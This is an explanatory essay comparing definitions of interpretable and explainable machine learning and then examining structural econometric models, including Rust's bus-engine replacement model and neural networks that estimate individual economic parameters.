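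Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so ProPublica's model could assign weight to race even if COMPAS depended on it only through those two variables. The linear model therefore could not establish whether COMPAS depends on race in any other way, and outsiders cannot inspect the program to check.

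Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, tried to bring both approaches under one definition. They define interpretable machine learning as using machine-learning models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. This is closer to explaining the world with a model than to explaining the model, although they add that the relationships are generally not causal. They judge an interpretation by three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the chosen problem.

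The criteria separate errors that are easy to confuse. The ferry line has perfect predictive accuracy on the company's records, but the rule about summer and winter has poor descriptive accuracy as an account of that line. The figure of 37.5 passengers per euro describes the line exactly and would be relevant to someone checking the formula, but a manager can't learn from it what a higher fare would do. Murdoch and colleagues also advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data or the model change slightly. An example is the insurer's coefficient on age in the previous section, which halved when latitude entered the regression.

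Murdoch and colleagues say that practitioners often face a trade-off, because a simple model is easy to describe but may predict less well. Rudin calls the belief in a necessary trade-off a myth. In her project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped her team to correct the data, which improved the predictions far more. She also reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Both examples involve records with meaningful columns, where she expects simple models to do well. The two accounts are closer on images, since Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, and Murdoch and colleagues say that complicated models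 usually perform better in image analysis.

### Should the two words mean different things?

By 2019 some researchers were using "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, while others treated them as opposites. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a large survey by Arrieta and colleagues, adopted Lipton's levels of transparency but nested them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't imply this, because a person can compute 2x₁ + 3x₂ by hand without knowing what x₁ and x₂ stand for. According to *NEWRON* (2021), a paper on a new design of artificial neuron, Arrieta and colleagues see interpretability as a passive feature of a model, meaning that a person can understand how it works. They see explainability as an active feature, which covers anything someone does to show how the model works.

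Broniatowski (2021) makes a different proposal in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He draws on experiments about how people understand numbers and texts. In his account, an interpretation places a model's output in context by relating it to the system's purpose and the user's goals, while an explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to the output. For instance, a car's "check engine" light may come on because the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, which is the explanation. The driver's interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. Similarly, someone planning a day at the beach may interpret a forecast of a 6.1342 per cent chance of rain as essentially no chance.

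| | Interpretable, or interpretation | Explainable, or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Presentable to a person in understandable terms | Part of interpretability |
| Miller | An observer can understand the cause of a decision | "Explainable" means the same as "interpretable" |
| Rudin | A model with a form restricted to be useful or to fit knowledge of the subject | A second model that imitates a black box |
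| Arrieta and colleagues | A person can understand how the model works | Someone acts to bring out how it works |
| Broniatowski | What the output means for the user's goals | How the mechanism produced the output |

The last three rows all distinguish the two words, but in different ways. Rudin calls a short list of rules that anyone can follow interpretable, while Broniatowski counts the rules themselves as an explanation. Someone who asks for an "explainable" model may therefore receive the transparent model that Rudin recommends or the imitation that she rejects. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, Rudin and others complain that papers about explainability are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow.

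The disagreement is partly about words, but it also involves two real differences between accounts of a model. An account may follow the model's own calculations or only approximate its outputs, and it may show people how an output arose or what the output means for them. Researchers can describe both differences without reserving "interpretable" or "explainable" for one side.

Official documents don't use the terms consistently either. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard for AI terminology, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call interpretability. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article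 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 13 fits Broniatowski's sense of interpretation quite well. An Article 86 explanation can contain less than an explanation in his sense, because it need not describe the mechanism inside the model, but it must also cover the decision itself, which may include steps taken by people.

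American credit law is stricter about accuracy. Broniatowski quotes Regulation B, which requires a lender that refuses an application to give the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". An imitation of the lender's model that matched its refusals but used other inputs would not meet this standard. Broniatowski also cites the EU's data protection regulation, whose Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Recitals are part of the regulation's preamble and are not binding in themselves.

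### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Most of these terms remain in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by Lipton's three levels of transparency. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* cites the paper by Murdoch and colleagues, although a citation doesn't show that physicists apply the three criteria. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) recommend drawing a definition of explanation from work such as Miller's. They still use Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation, but object that researchers treat these levels separately and rarely check whether a numerical measure predicts any benefit to users. They also keep the division between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation made by Rudin, who is a co-author, but concede that large language models and many other modern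 systems have no known interpretable-by-design form.

The most important new term is "mechanistic interpretability", the study of a neural network's internal computations. Its practitioners ask how a model works, which is Lipton's question about transparency, but they study networks that nobody could simulate by hand. Because they analyze these networks after training, Moshkovitz and colleagues class their work as post-hoc explainability, even though Rudin reserves the word "interpretability" for models that are understandable from the start. Lipton had already said that his division between transparency and post-hoc interpretability was not absolute, because some post-hoc analyses try to establish what a model's parameters do.

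Moshkovitz and colleagues measured how often researchers define "interpretability" or "explainability". They searched for these and related words in the abstracts of papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the period as 2023–2024, but their results also include ICLR 2025. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected the papers that were mainly about explainability and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. Of the 617 papers, 11 per cent contained a formal definition of either term, 77 per cent proposed a new method, 11 per cent included a study with users, and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. Mechanistic interpretability was the main topic of 19 per cent on average across the conferences, and of 30 per cent at ICLR 2025.

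The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with the language model on 22 of them (88 per cent). Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. This uncertainty matters most for the low figures. If the model were wrong 12 per cent of the time, whether the correct answer was yes or no, it would label 12 per cent of papers as containing formal definitions even if none did. Its errors may not be so evenly spread, but the 11 per cent figures are only rough estimates. The broad contrast is more reliable, because no plausible error rate would turn 11 per cent into a majority or make new methods rare.

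The sample also covers more than the post-hoc explanations that Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise. The language model classified a quarter of the papers as primarily about these explanations and half as primarily about models interpretable by construction. It recorded the papers' claims but did not assess whether their definitions were good.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people who had worked with explanations, and excluded nine who had used only interpretable models. Twenty-four of the remaining 34 worked in universities, so the group represents researchers better than industry. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 different attribution methods. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped them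 moderately or significantly. The paper warns that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and notes that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

For Moshkovitz and colleagues, the remedy is to say what each explanation is for, who will use it and what result would count against it. They direct this criticism at methods that promise to help users, and exempt research on a network's internals that aims at scientific understanding. They do not offer a general definition of explanation, which they list among the field's open problems as the "holy grail". (Researchers have proposed formal criteria for particular kinds of explanation, and these need separate treatment.)

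### Is the concept needed at all?

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2019) disputes that the field needs such a definition. According to Andrea Pederferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan holds that "interpretability" and related concepts are neither intuitively clear nor easy to implement, and that people mostly want them as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy. She concludes that developers should concentrate on those ethical and epistemic goals and use whatever tools achieve them.

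Doshi-Velez and Kim had already accepted part of this in 2017. They observed that once researchers formally defined fairness and privacy, work on both flourished without needing interpretability. But they also argued that goals and tests may not be enough, because people often cannot state their goals completely. A lender can test a model only for the kinds of discrimination it has thought of, and an engineer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. In such cases, seeing how a model reaches its outputs may expose a problem that no test covers.

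Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The prediction was correct for the hospital records because doctors had treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put patients with asthma in danger. Testing its accuracy on similar records would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could see how the model treated asthma might well have noticed it.

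Krishnan could reply that the hospital had chosen the wrong target. It needed to know how patients would fare without the extra treatment, and looking inside the model was just one way to discover the error. This reply seems right, and it suggests that "make the model interpretable" is a poor instruction without a stated purpose. But it doesn't show that the hospital would have noticed its error by other means.

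In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also defend interpretability by what it can do. They want researchers to use it to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, detect faulty mechanisms behind a model's outputs, and predict failures. They say that claims about a model's workings must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve this purpose. A specific claim about the pneumonia model, such as that it lowers the predicted risk for asthma patients, can meet these conditions without a general definition of interpretability.

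Krishnan's argument is weaker when understanding is itself the goal. Twenty of the 34 people in Moshkovitz's survey wanted explanations to understand patterns in data, and only three mentioned compliance with regulations. Krishnan can accept this because she includes epistemic goals among the ends worth pursuing, but she would still expect scientists to say what kind of understanding they want.

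## What makes an estimate interpretable to an economist?

Many economists call an estimate interpretable when it measures a named part of someone's decision, such as a cost, a willingness to pay, or a discount factor (the weight a person gives to the next period's gains and losses relative to this period's). The 20 cents a ferry traveller would pay to save a minute fits this definition, but the 37.5 in the line fitted to the company's records doesn't measure part of anyone's decision.

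Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026) say in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* that a structural model's estimates are interpretable in this sense because the model obeys restrictions from theory, and that the estimates can therefore be used directly in decisions, counterfactuals and policy. The model need not be simple. In one of the best-known examples, a study of bus engines, a computer has to solve an equation with 90 unknowns every time it tries new parameter values, but only two of the model's parameters describe costs, and a mechanic could discuss both.

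### Parameters that survive a change of policy

The idea goes back to Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), which used the example of a car. Someone could drive on a flat, dry road and measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator. They could then drive at a chosen speed, but they would learn nothing about how the engine works, and the relationship would fail as soon as any part of the car changed. Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the extent that it holds when other parts of the system change.

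In letters from May to July 1943, Trygve Haavelmo had discussed a similar distinction with Jakob Marschak, the new research director of the Cowles Commission, a centre for econometrics at the University of Chicago. *The “meteorological” and the “engineering” type of econometric inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) presents these letters. A meteorologist forecasts a system that he leaves alone, whereas an engineer needs to know how a system will behave after he has altered it.

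In an essay of 1953, Marschak asked what a person needs to know in order to predict the effects of a tax on a monopolist's product. The ferry company can stand in for his monopolist. On a summer day, 1,000 − 25p people cross at a fare of p. The boat sails anyway, so suppose that an extra passenger costs the company nothing. If the government takes a tax of t euros per passenger, the company's daily profit, apart from fixed costs, is

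(p − t) × (1,000 − 25p)

and the fare that makes this largest is p = 20 + t/2. Without a tax the best fare is €20, which is what the company charges. With a tax of €4 it is €22, so 450 people cross and the government collects €1,800 a day.

If the tax had often changed in the past, an analyst could have found this result by comparing fares and passenger numbers under different tax rates, without knowing anything about demand or costs. But if there has never been a tax, the records contain no such comparison, and the analyst has to work out the new fare from the demand curve, the costs and the company's goal. Marschak concluded that the knowledge an analyst needs depends on the change being considered, and that many questions do not require knowing the whole structure.

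Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, make the same point about work. In their simplest model, a person chooses how many hours to work to maximize utility, which depends on consumption and leisure. Consumption equals the hourly wage times the hours worked, plus any other income, and leisure is the remaining time. To learn how a higher wage affects hours, a researcher needs only wages that vary for reasons unrelated to people's tastes. To predict the response to an income tax with several brackets, especially a new one, the researcher may need to know the utility function.

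Galiani and Pantano define structure as whatever stays the same when the environment changes, and credit this view to Marschak and Leonid Hurwicz. In 1962 Hurwicz added that a relationship is structural only relative to a given set of interventions. The ferry's demand curve stays the same if the company changes the fare or the government taxes the company, so it is structural for both interventions. It isn't structural for the building of a bridge to the island, because the bridge gives travellers a new alternative and so changes the curve. An economist who calls a parameter "structural" without saying which changes leave it the same has therefore made an incomplete claim.

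The best-known use of this idea is Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of the large models that governments used to forecast the effects of economic policy. Their equations summarised how households and firms had behaved in the past, but that behaviour was a response to past policy and would change when policy changed. For example, people spend less of a tax cut that they expect to be temporary than of one they expect to last, so an equation fitted to one kind gives poor forecasts for the other. An official forecasting revenue from the ferry tax would make the same error by assuming that the summer fare would stay at €20, as it always had. The official would expect €2,000 a day and receive €1,800.

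Lucas's remedy was to estimate the tastes and technology from which people's behaviour follows. Economists call these the primitives of a model. According to Galiani and Pantano, the traditional approach needs two main assumptions to recover them: the economist has identified the decision-maker's goal correctly, and the decision-maker succeeds in finding the best way to reach it. (Whether such models are right is a separate question from whether their parameters have a meaning.)

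### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, estimated the primitives of a decision made by Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the current engine or install a rebuilt one. An old engine cost more to maintain and was more likely to break down with passengers on board, but a replacement cost between $7,500 and $9,500.

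Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust used 104 of these buses for his main estimates, which gave him 8,156 monthly observations and 60 engine replacements. Oddly, Zurcher replaced engines 57,600 miles earlier on average in the newer buses than in the 1975 model, even though each replacement cost about 25 per cent more.

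Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, counted in steps of 5,000 miles. In the simplest version of the model, the monthly payoffs are

keep: −c(x) + ε₀
replace: −RC + ε₁

where c(x) = 0.001 × θ × x. RC is the cost of a replacement after deducting the old engine's scrap value. The function c(x) is the extra monthly cost of running an engine with mileage x instead of a new one. It includes maintenance and Zurcher's own estimate of the goodwill that the company loses through breakdowns, which no accounts would show. The parameter θ determines how fast this cost rises.

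The two ε terms stand for things that Zurcher knew and Rust did not. For instance, a driver may have reported that the bus was running smoothly, or all the service bays may have been full. Without these terms, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. In *Lecture notes* on Rust's paper, Shum observes that such a model could not explain why Zurcher might replace one engine at 20,000 miles and keep another with the same mileage. In the full records, the mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000.

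Zurcher also had to think ahead, since a new engine saves money for years. Economists handle this with a value function, V, which is the expected total of all present and future payoffs if he makes the best choice every month. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x, ε) = the larger of −c(x) + ε₀ + β·EV(x) and −RC + ε₁ + β·EV(0)

Here β is the discount factor, and EV(x) is the expected value of next month's V if the bus leaves the garage with mileage x. Replacing the engine resets the mileage to 0. The equation reduces a problem about the whole future to one comparison a month, provided we can calculate EV.

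Rust assumed that the ε terms are drawn afresh each month from a particular bell-like distribution, called the extreme value distribution. The probability of replacement then has a simple form, known as a logit:

P(replace | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(RC − c(x) − β[EV(0) − EV(x)]))

This is a conditional choice probability, the probability of an action given the situation the researcher observes. The term in square brackets is the future advantage of starting next month with a new engine.

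### Estimating the model

Rust's method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, looks for the values of RC and θ that make Zurcher's recorded decisions most probable. It goes through the following steps:

1. Estimate how mileage grows, using the odometer readings alone. The 1975 buses stayed in the same 5,000-mile step in 39 per cent of months, moved up one step in 60 per cent and moved up two in about 1 per cent.
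2. Choose trial values of RC and θ, and fix β.
3. Solve for EV at all 90 mileage steps. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from step 1, EV must satisfy

   EV(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ × log[exp(−c(x + j) + β·EV(x + j)) + exp(−RC + β·EV(0))]

EV appears on both sides of the equation. One way to solve it is to put any starting numbers on the right, calculate the left, put the results on the right, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. This works because β is below 1. Rust used a faster method that gives the same solution. The next step is to calculate P(replace | x) for every bus and month and multiply together the probabilities of what Zurcher did, which is P in the months when he replaced an engine and 1 − P in the others. The last step is to change RC and θ in the direction that raises this product, solve for EV again, and repeat until no change raises the product further.

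A final round estimates the mileage probabilities together with the costs. The algorithm gets its name from step 3, which looks for a fixed point (numbers that the equation returns unchanged) inside the search in step 5. On an IBM personal computer, one pass through steps 3 and 4 with the full data took about four minutes.

Rust did not estimate β along with the other parameters. He compared β = 0.9999, for a manager who plans far ahead, with β = 0, for a myopic one who considers only the current month. The data could not distinguish 0.9999 from 0.98. (What choices can and cannot reveal about a discount factor belongs to the problem of identification.)

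### What the estimates mean

With β = 0.9999, Rust obtained these results, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated RC | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Estimated θ | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |

RC and θ are in units set by the spread of the ε terms, so Rust used the actual replacement costs to convert them to dollars. For the 1975 buses, one unit is $7,513 / 10.08, or about $746, so 0.001 × 2.29 units is about $1.70. The same calculation for the newer buses gives about $3.91, slightly more than the $3.75 Rust reports. On these figures, Zurcher replaced the newer engines earlier because he believed their running costs rose more than twice as fast.

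This explanation makes sense of the odd pattern, but the evidence for it is moderate. The standard errors on θ are large. Rust's test overwhelmingly rejects the hypothesis that the two groups have the same parameters, but it also compares how many miles the buses travelled. Comparing his published likelihoods for the replacement decisions alone gives a p-value of about 0.014.

A calculation for one of the 1975 buses shows how the parts of the model fit together. At 450,000 miles x is 90, so the extra running cost is 0.001 × 2.29 × 90, or 0.21 units, about $154 a month. A manager who ignored the future would compare this with the engine's cost of 10.08 units and replace the engine with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^9.87), about once in 19,000 months. The model gives a probability of about 7 per cent, which requires the future advantage of a new engine to be 7.3 units, or about $5,400. Together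 with this month's saving, that is still about $1,900 less than the engine costs, so Zurcher replaces it only when circumstances that Rust could not see make up the difference.

The myopic model has no future term, so current costs alone must account for the same replacements. Its estimates for the 1975 buses are RC = 7.64 and θ = 71.5. At 450,000 miles the running cost is 6.44 units, so the probability of replacement is 1 / (1 + e^1.20), or about 23 per cent. Converted into dollars, a θ of 71.5 means that a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs about $4,200 a month more to run than one with a new engine. Rust regarded so steep a rise as implausible. He could object on these grounds because θ, unlike a weight inside a neural network, stands for a cost that people in the bus trade know something about.

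Rust also showed Zurcher several curves of how the probability of replacement changes with mileage and asked which best described his decisions. Zurcher chose those that level off at 7 or 8 per cent after 350,000 miles, and said that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. His answer helped Rust choose between cost functions that fitted about equally well, since there were very few observations beyond 300,000 miles. It is useful evidence, although people don't always describe their own decisions accurately.

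The statistical case against myopia is weaker than Rust's phrase "clearly reject" suggests. The p-value is 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. Pooling all the buses gives a far smaller p-value, but Rust's tests imply that they should not be pooled. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the analysis and found a mistake in the original program, which misclassified the mileage in months when Zurcher replaced an engine. Correcting it changed the estimated mileage probabilities slightly and left the p-values almost the same, at 0.029 and 0.052.

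The assumption that the ε terms are drawn afresh each month is also doubtful. If it holds, last month's decision should not help to predict this month's once the mileage is known. Rust found no strong evidence against this for the 1975 buses, but he rejected it for the newer ones, with a p-value of 0.004. He suspected that the buses differed in lasting ways that his records did not show. If so, the estimates for the newer buses combine Zurcher's costs with those differences.

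### Demand at prices nobody has charged

Finally, Rust predicted how many engines Zurcher would buy at other prices. He changed RC, kept the other parameters fixed, solved the Bellman equation again, and calculated how often engines would be replaced in the long run. At the actual price, the model for the 1975 buses predicts an average of about 288,000 miles at replacement, compared with 257,000 in the records. Since these buses covered roughly 3,100 miles a month in the model, its prediction amounts to one new engine per bus every seven to eight years.

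A regression of replacements on engine prices could not have produced a demand curve, because prices had hardly changed. The structural model uses variation in mileage instead. Zurcher's decisions at different mileages show how he weighed running costs against the cost of an engine, and the model assumes he would weigh a different engine price in the same way.

The forward-looking and myopic models give the same prediction at the actual price of parts, which was $4,343. The myopic model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking model at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. Records from a period of stable prices cannot show directly which model is right at other prices, so the forecast relies on the case for a high discount factor, including Rust's judgement about plausible running costs. In *Machine learning and structural econometrics*, Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2020)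 describe counterfactual predictions of this kind as the key goal of structural econometrics. They expect machine learning to widen the range of questions that economists can study, but not to replace human knowledge in building the models.

### Neural networks that supply the parameters

Rust gave all the buses in a group the same two cost parameters. In many applications the parameters differ from person to person, and economic theory rarely determines how. Farrell and colleagues use a neural network to learn these differences and economic theory to set the rest of the model.

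An ordinary structural model finds the parameters θ that minimize the average of a loss ℓ(y, t, θ), which measures how badly the model fits. Here y is the outcome and t is the variable that a decision-maker can set, such as a price. Farrell and colleagues replace θ with a function θ(x) of a person's characteristics, so that the loss becomes

ℓ(y, t, θ(x))

The network takes x as its input, and its last hidden layer outputs the parameters of the economic formula instead of a prediction. A final layer puts these parameters and the price t into the formula. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve the fit of the whole formula. Because the price enters only in the final layer, the formula determines the form of the relationship between price and demand.

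The data come from a field experiment in which a South African lender mailed loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates. Bertrand and others had analysed it in 2010. Farrell and colleagues used data on 40,507 high-risk customers, of whom 2,371 applied for a loan.

They first ignored the differences between customers and looked for the interest rate that would earn the most revenue. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a neural network and a logit to predict the share of customers who would apply at each rate. Within the range of rates that the lender had offered, a smoothed forest, the network and the logit all gave believable demand curves. Beyond that range, the forest's curve was flat, because every decision tree predicts a constant past its last split. The forest therefore predicted that the same share of customers would apply however high the rate was,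 which made the best rate infinite. The network's curves were also wrong outside the range, while the logit gave a reasonable best rate.

This comparison favours the logit partly by construction. If P(r) is the share of customers who apply at rate r, and θ₂ is the coefficient on the rate, revenue is proportional to r × P(r). When θ₂ is negative, a logit curve always has exactly one peak, where

r × |θ₂| × (1 − P(r)) = 1

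Any downward-sloping logit would therefore have given a finite answer, whether or not customers behave that way at rates the lender never offered. Farrell and colleagues accept that extrapolation depends on assumptions rather than data. They think these assumptions should come from economics, because a forest also relies on assumptions, but ones that were not chosen to make economic sense.

In the full application, the utility of applying for a loan is

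θ₁(x) + θ₂(x) × r + ε

The first parameter depends on eight facts about the customer and eleven features of the advertisement, and the second depends only on the facts about the customer. The network is small, with two hidden layers of ten units each. At the average rate of 8.4 per cent, the estimated average effect of the rate on the probability of applying was −0.263, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.354 to −0.173. A rise of one percentage point in the rate would lower the share of customers who apply by about a quarter of a percentage point, from 5.9 per cent. The original study's estimate was −0.29, and a simple logit without differences between customers gave −0.25.

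The network left the average almost unchanged but found considerable differences between customers. Farrell and colleagues used these differences to calculate the most profitable rate for each person. These rates averaged 14.26 per cent, with an interval from 13.26 to 15.26, and the expected profit was about 5 cents for each dollar offered. They used double machine learning to correct both results for errors in the network's estimates. The correction moved the profit estimate outside the interval calculated without it.

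These figures are an illustration, not advice to lenders. Only 280 customers defaulted, too few to estimate how the risk differs between people, so the calculation gives everyone the same probability of default at a given rate. The average recommended rate is also far above the average in the experiment, and the narrow interval is calculated assuming that the logit formula is correct.

For each customer, θ₂(x) measures how strongly that customer responds to the interest rate, as it would in a textbook model. This makes the model interpretable in the economist's sense, as an account of choices. But a neural network computes θ₂ from eight facts about the customer, and explaining why it rates one customer as more sensitive than another involves the usual difficulties of explaining a network, so the model is largely opaque in Lipton's sense.

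### Values of time from an unrestricted network

Researchers who study travel have tried a more radical approach, in which a network learns the whole utility function. They then calculate economic quantities from its slopes. One of these is the value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save a minute:

value of time = (change in utility per extra minute) / (change in utility per extra euro)

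In the ferry model this is −0.20 / −1, or 20 cents, for every traveller. A network has a different pair of slopes for each trip, and a computer can calculate them exactly. The same slopes are used to calculate an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the probability of a choice when its price rises by 1 per cent.

In *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (2020), Shenhao Wang, Qingyi Wang and Jinhua Zhao applied this approach to a survey in which people chose between ways of travelling. They calculated everything that economists usually take from a choice model, including elasticities and values of time. But some of the results were unreliable because they depended heavily on settings such as network size, differed between networks trained on the same data, and could vary irregularly from one traveller to the next.

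The formula shows why. Suppose that at one point a network's utility falls by 0.03 per minute and by 0.15 per euro. The value of time is then 20 cents a minute, or €12 an hour. If utility falls by only 0.003 per euro at a nearby point, the value there is €600 an hour. If utility rises slightly with cost, the value is negative, which implies that the traveller would pay to spend longer on the bus. The network's predictions can be almost the same in all three cases, and training rewards only accurate predictions.

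Wang and his co-authors found that averages over many travellers or many trained networks were more dependable than individual values. But an average can hide unreliable individual values, and a planner needs those values to know who would pay for a faster train. The method of Farrell and colleagues reduces this problem by fixing how price enters utility, but doesn't remove it, because the general method doesn't force θ₂(x) to be negative for every customer.

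### Transparency about the data

Readers can understand what a parameter means without seeing how the data determine its estimate. Readers of Rust's paper can understand what RC stands for, but they can't easily see which features of the 4,292 monthly observations on the 1975 buses make its estimate 10.08 instead of 8. Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro have studied this problem under the name "transparency", which Lipton used for a model whose workings a person can follow. They instead call research transparent to the extent that readers who doubt some of its assumptions can work out what they would conclude under different ones.

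One of their tools, from a 2017 paper, is a measure of sensitivity. Many structural estimates come from choosing parameters that bring a model's predictions as close as possible to a list of statistics from the data. Let G be the matrix of slopes that shows how the gaps between predictions and statistics change with each parameter, and let W be the weights that the researcher gives to the gaps. The sensitivity matrix is

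Λ = −(GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀW

If a doubtful assumption shifts the gaps by a small amount, multiplying Λ by that shift gives the approximate bias in each parameter. A reader can do this without having the data or re-estimating the model.

The ferry forecast is simple enough to do by hand. A euro on the fare loses 25 passengers. If S people a day crossed on the slow boat, its 20 extra minutes lost 500 − S passengers, so the value of a minute is

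(500 − S) / (20 × 25) = (500 − S) / 500 euros

With S = 400 this is 20 cents, and every additional passenger on the slow boat lowers it by 0.2 cents. Suppose a reader suspects that the boat broke down mostly in bad weather, and that the weather alone kept 50 people at home. Without the bad weather S would have been 450, which lowers the value of a minute to 10 cents. The extra half hour on the new route costs each traveller €3 instead of €6, and the forecast at a fare of €14 rises from 200 passengers to 230.

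The same reasoning applies to the dollar figures for Zurcher's buses. Rust converted his estimates into dollars using the replacement costs that Zurcher supplied, so the dollar figures are proportional to those costs. If the replacement cost of $7,513 for the 1975 buses was 10 per cent too high, the $1.70 is also 10 per cent too high.

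## Do structural models explain more than causal effects and correlations do?

Economists who defend structural models claim that these models can be used to predict the effect of a policy nobody has tried, show who gains and who loses from it, and identify people's reasons for what they do. Rust (2010) argues in *Comments on: "Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics"* that statistical models that bypass economic theory typically cannot be used to answer questions about individual welfare or about policies that don't yet exist.

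The ferry company's summer fare rise from €20 to €22 illustrates the claim about gains and losses. In the coin-toss experiment, 450 people a day still crossed at the higher fare and 50 stayed at home. The 450 lose €2 each, or €900 in total. The other 50 would have paid €20 but not €22, so each loses at most €2, and the total loss to travellers is between €900 and €1,000. If willingness to pay is spread evenly, as the structural account assumes, the total is €950. An economist can therefore get most of the answer from the experiment and one assumption, that people take the option they prefer. Without that assumption, the experiment shows only what people did, and nobody could conclude that the 50 had lost anything.

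The claim about reasons is harder to assess, because it depends on what counts as an explanation.

### Are reasons a separate kind of explanation?

One view is that structural models provide a kind of explanation that causal effects and correlations do not. They show that an action made sense given what the person wanted and believed, or that an outcome was an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds instead that structural models are causal models. In his framework, each equation represents a mechanism, and the equations can be used together to answer questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Pearl's view is compatible with the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which an explanation shows how an outcome would have differed if its causes had been different, and is deeper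 if the relationship behind it holds under a wider range of changes.

If reasons are a separate kind of explanation, a structural model must correctly describe what people want and believe to explain their behavior, and a model that correctly forecasts the effects of every policy could still fail to explain. If structural explanation is instead causal, a model explains more than an experiment only if it correctly predicts the effects of more changes. Its advantage is a matter of degree, and researchers can test it.

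Suppose that the ferry's travellers don't weigh anything up, and each follows a fixed rule such as "cross if the ticket costs less than €21". If the limits in these rules are spread evenly between €0 and €40, the same number of people cross at every fare as in the original account. Their reasons are different, but no experiment that changes only the fare could reveal this. The slow boat could, because 500 people would still have taken it at €20 if they had considered only the fare, and 400 did. Travellers' reasons therefore affect what happens when something other than the fare changes. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if the reason caused the action, since people can have reasons that they don't act on.

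Equilibrium seems a better candidate for a separate kind. Suppose two companies run boats to another island, an extra passenger costs them nothing, and each company carries

500 − 30 × (its own fare) + 10 × (its rival's fare)

passengers a day. A company earns most by charging (500 + 10 × its rival's fare) / 60. If the rival charges €16, the best reply is €11, the best reply to that is about €10.17, and further replies approach €10. Starting from €4, the replies are €9, €9.83 and so on, again approaching €10. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1983 that such explanations are not causal, because the outcome is the same whatever path led to it. However, the equilibrium still depends on causes. If more people wanted to travel and the 500 became 600, both fares would settle at €12. The explanation leaves out the history of the fares but shows what would change them.

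Economists who want more than an estimated effect often ask for a mechanism, which is a more detailed causal explanation. Mouchart, Orsi and Wunsch (2020), in *Causality in Econometric Modeling*, report James Heckman's complaint that the usual statistical framework for treatment effects is a black box because it leaves out the factors that determine the outcome. They also cite the view that a theory explains by proposing a mechanism, "in other words a causal chain".

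The causal view therefore covers most of what people want from an account of reasons. The views still disagree when no possible change could distinguish between two accounts. Someone who treats reasons as separate from causal effects will insist that at most one of the accounts is correct, while on the causal view the difference between them explains nothing further. Economists rarely face such a case. They usually want to know whether a structural model will correctly predict the effects of a particular change, and several studies have checked this.

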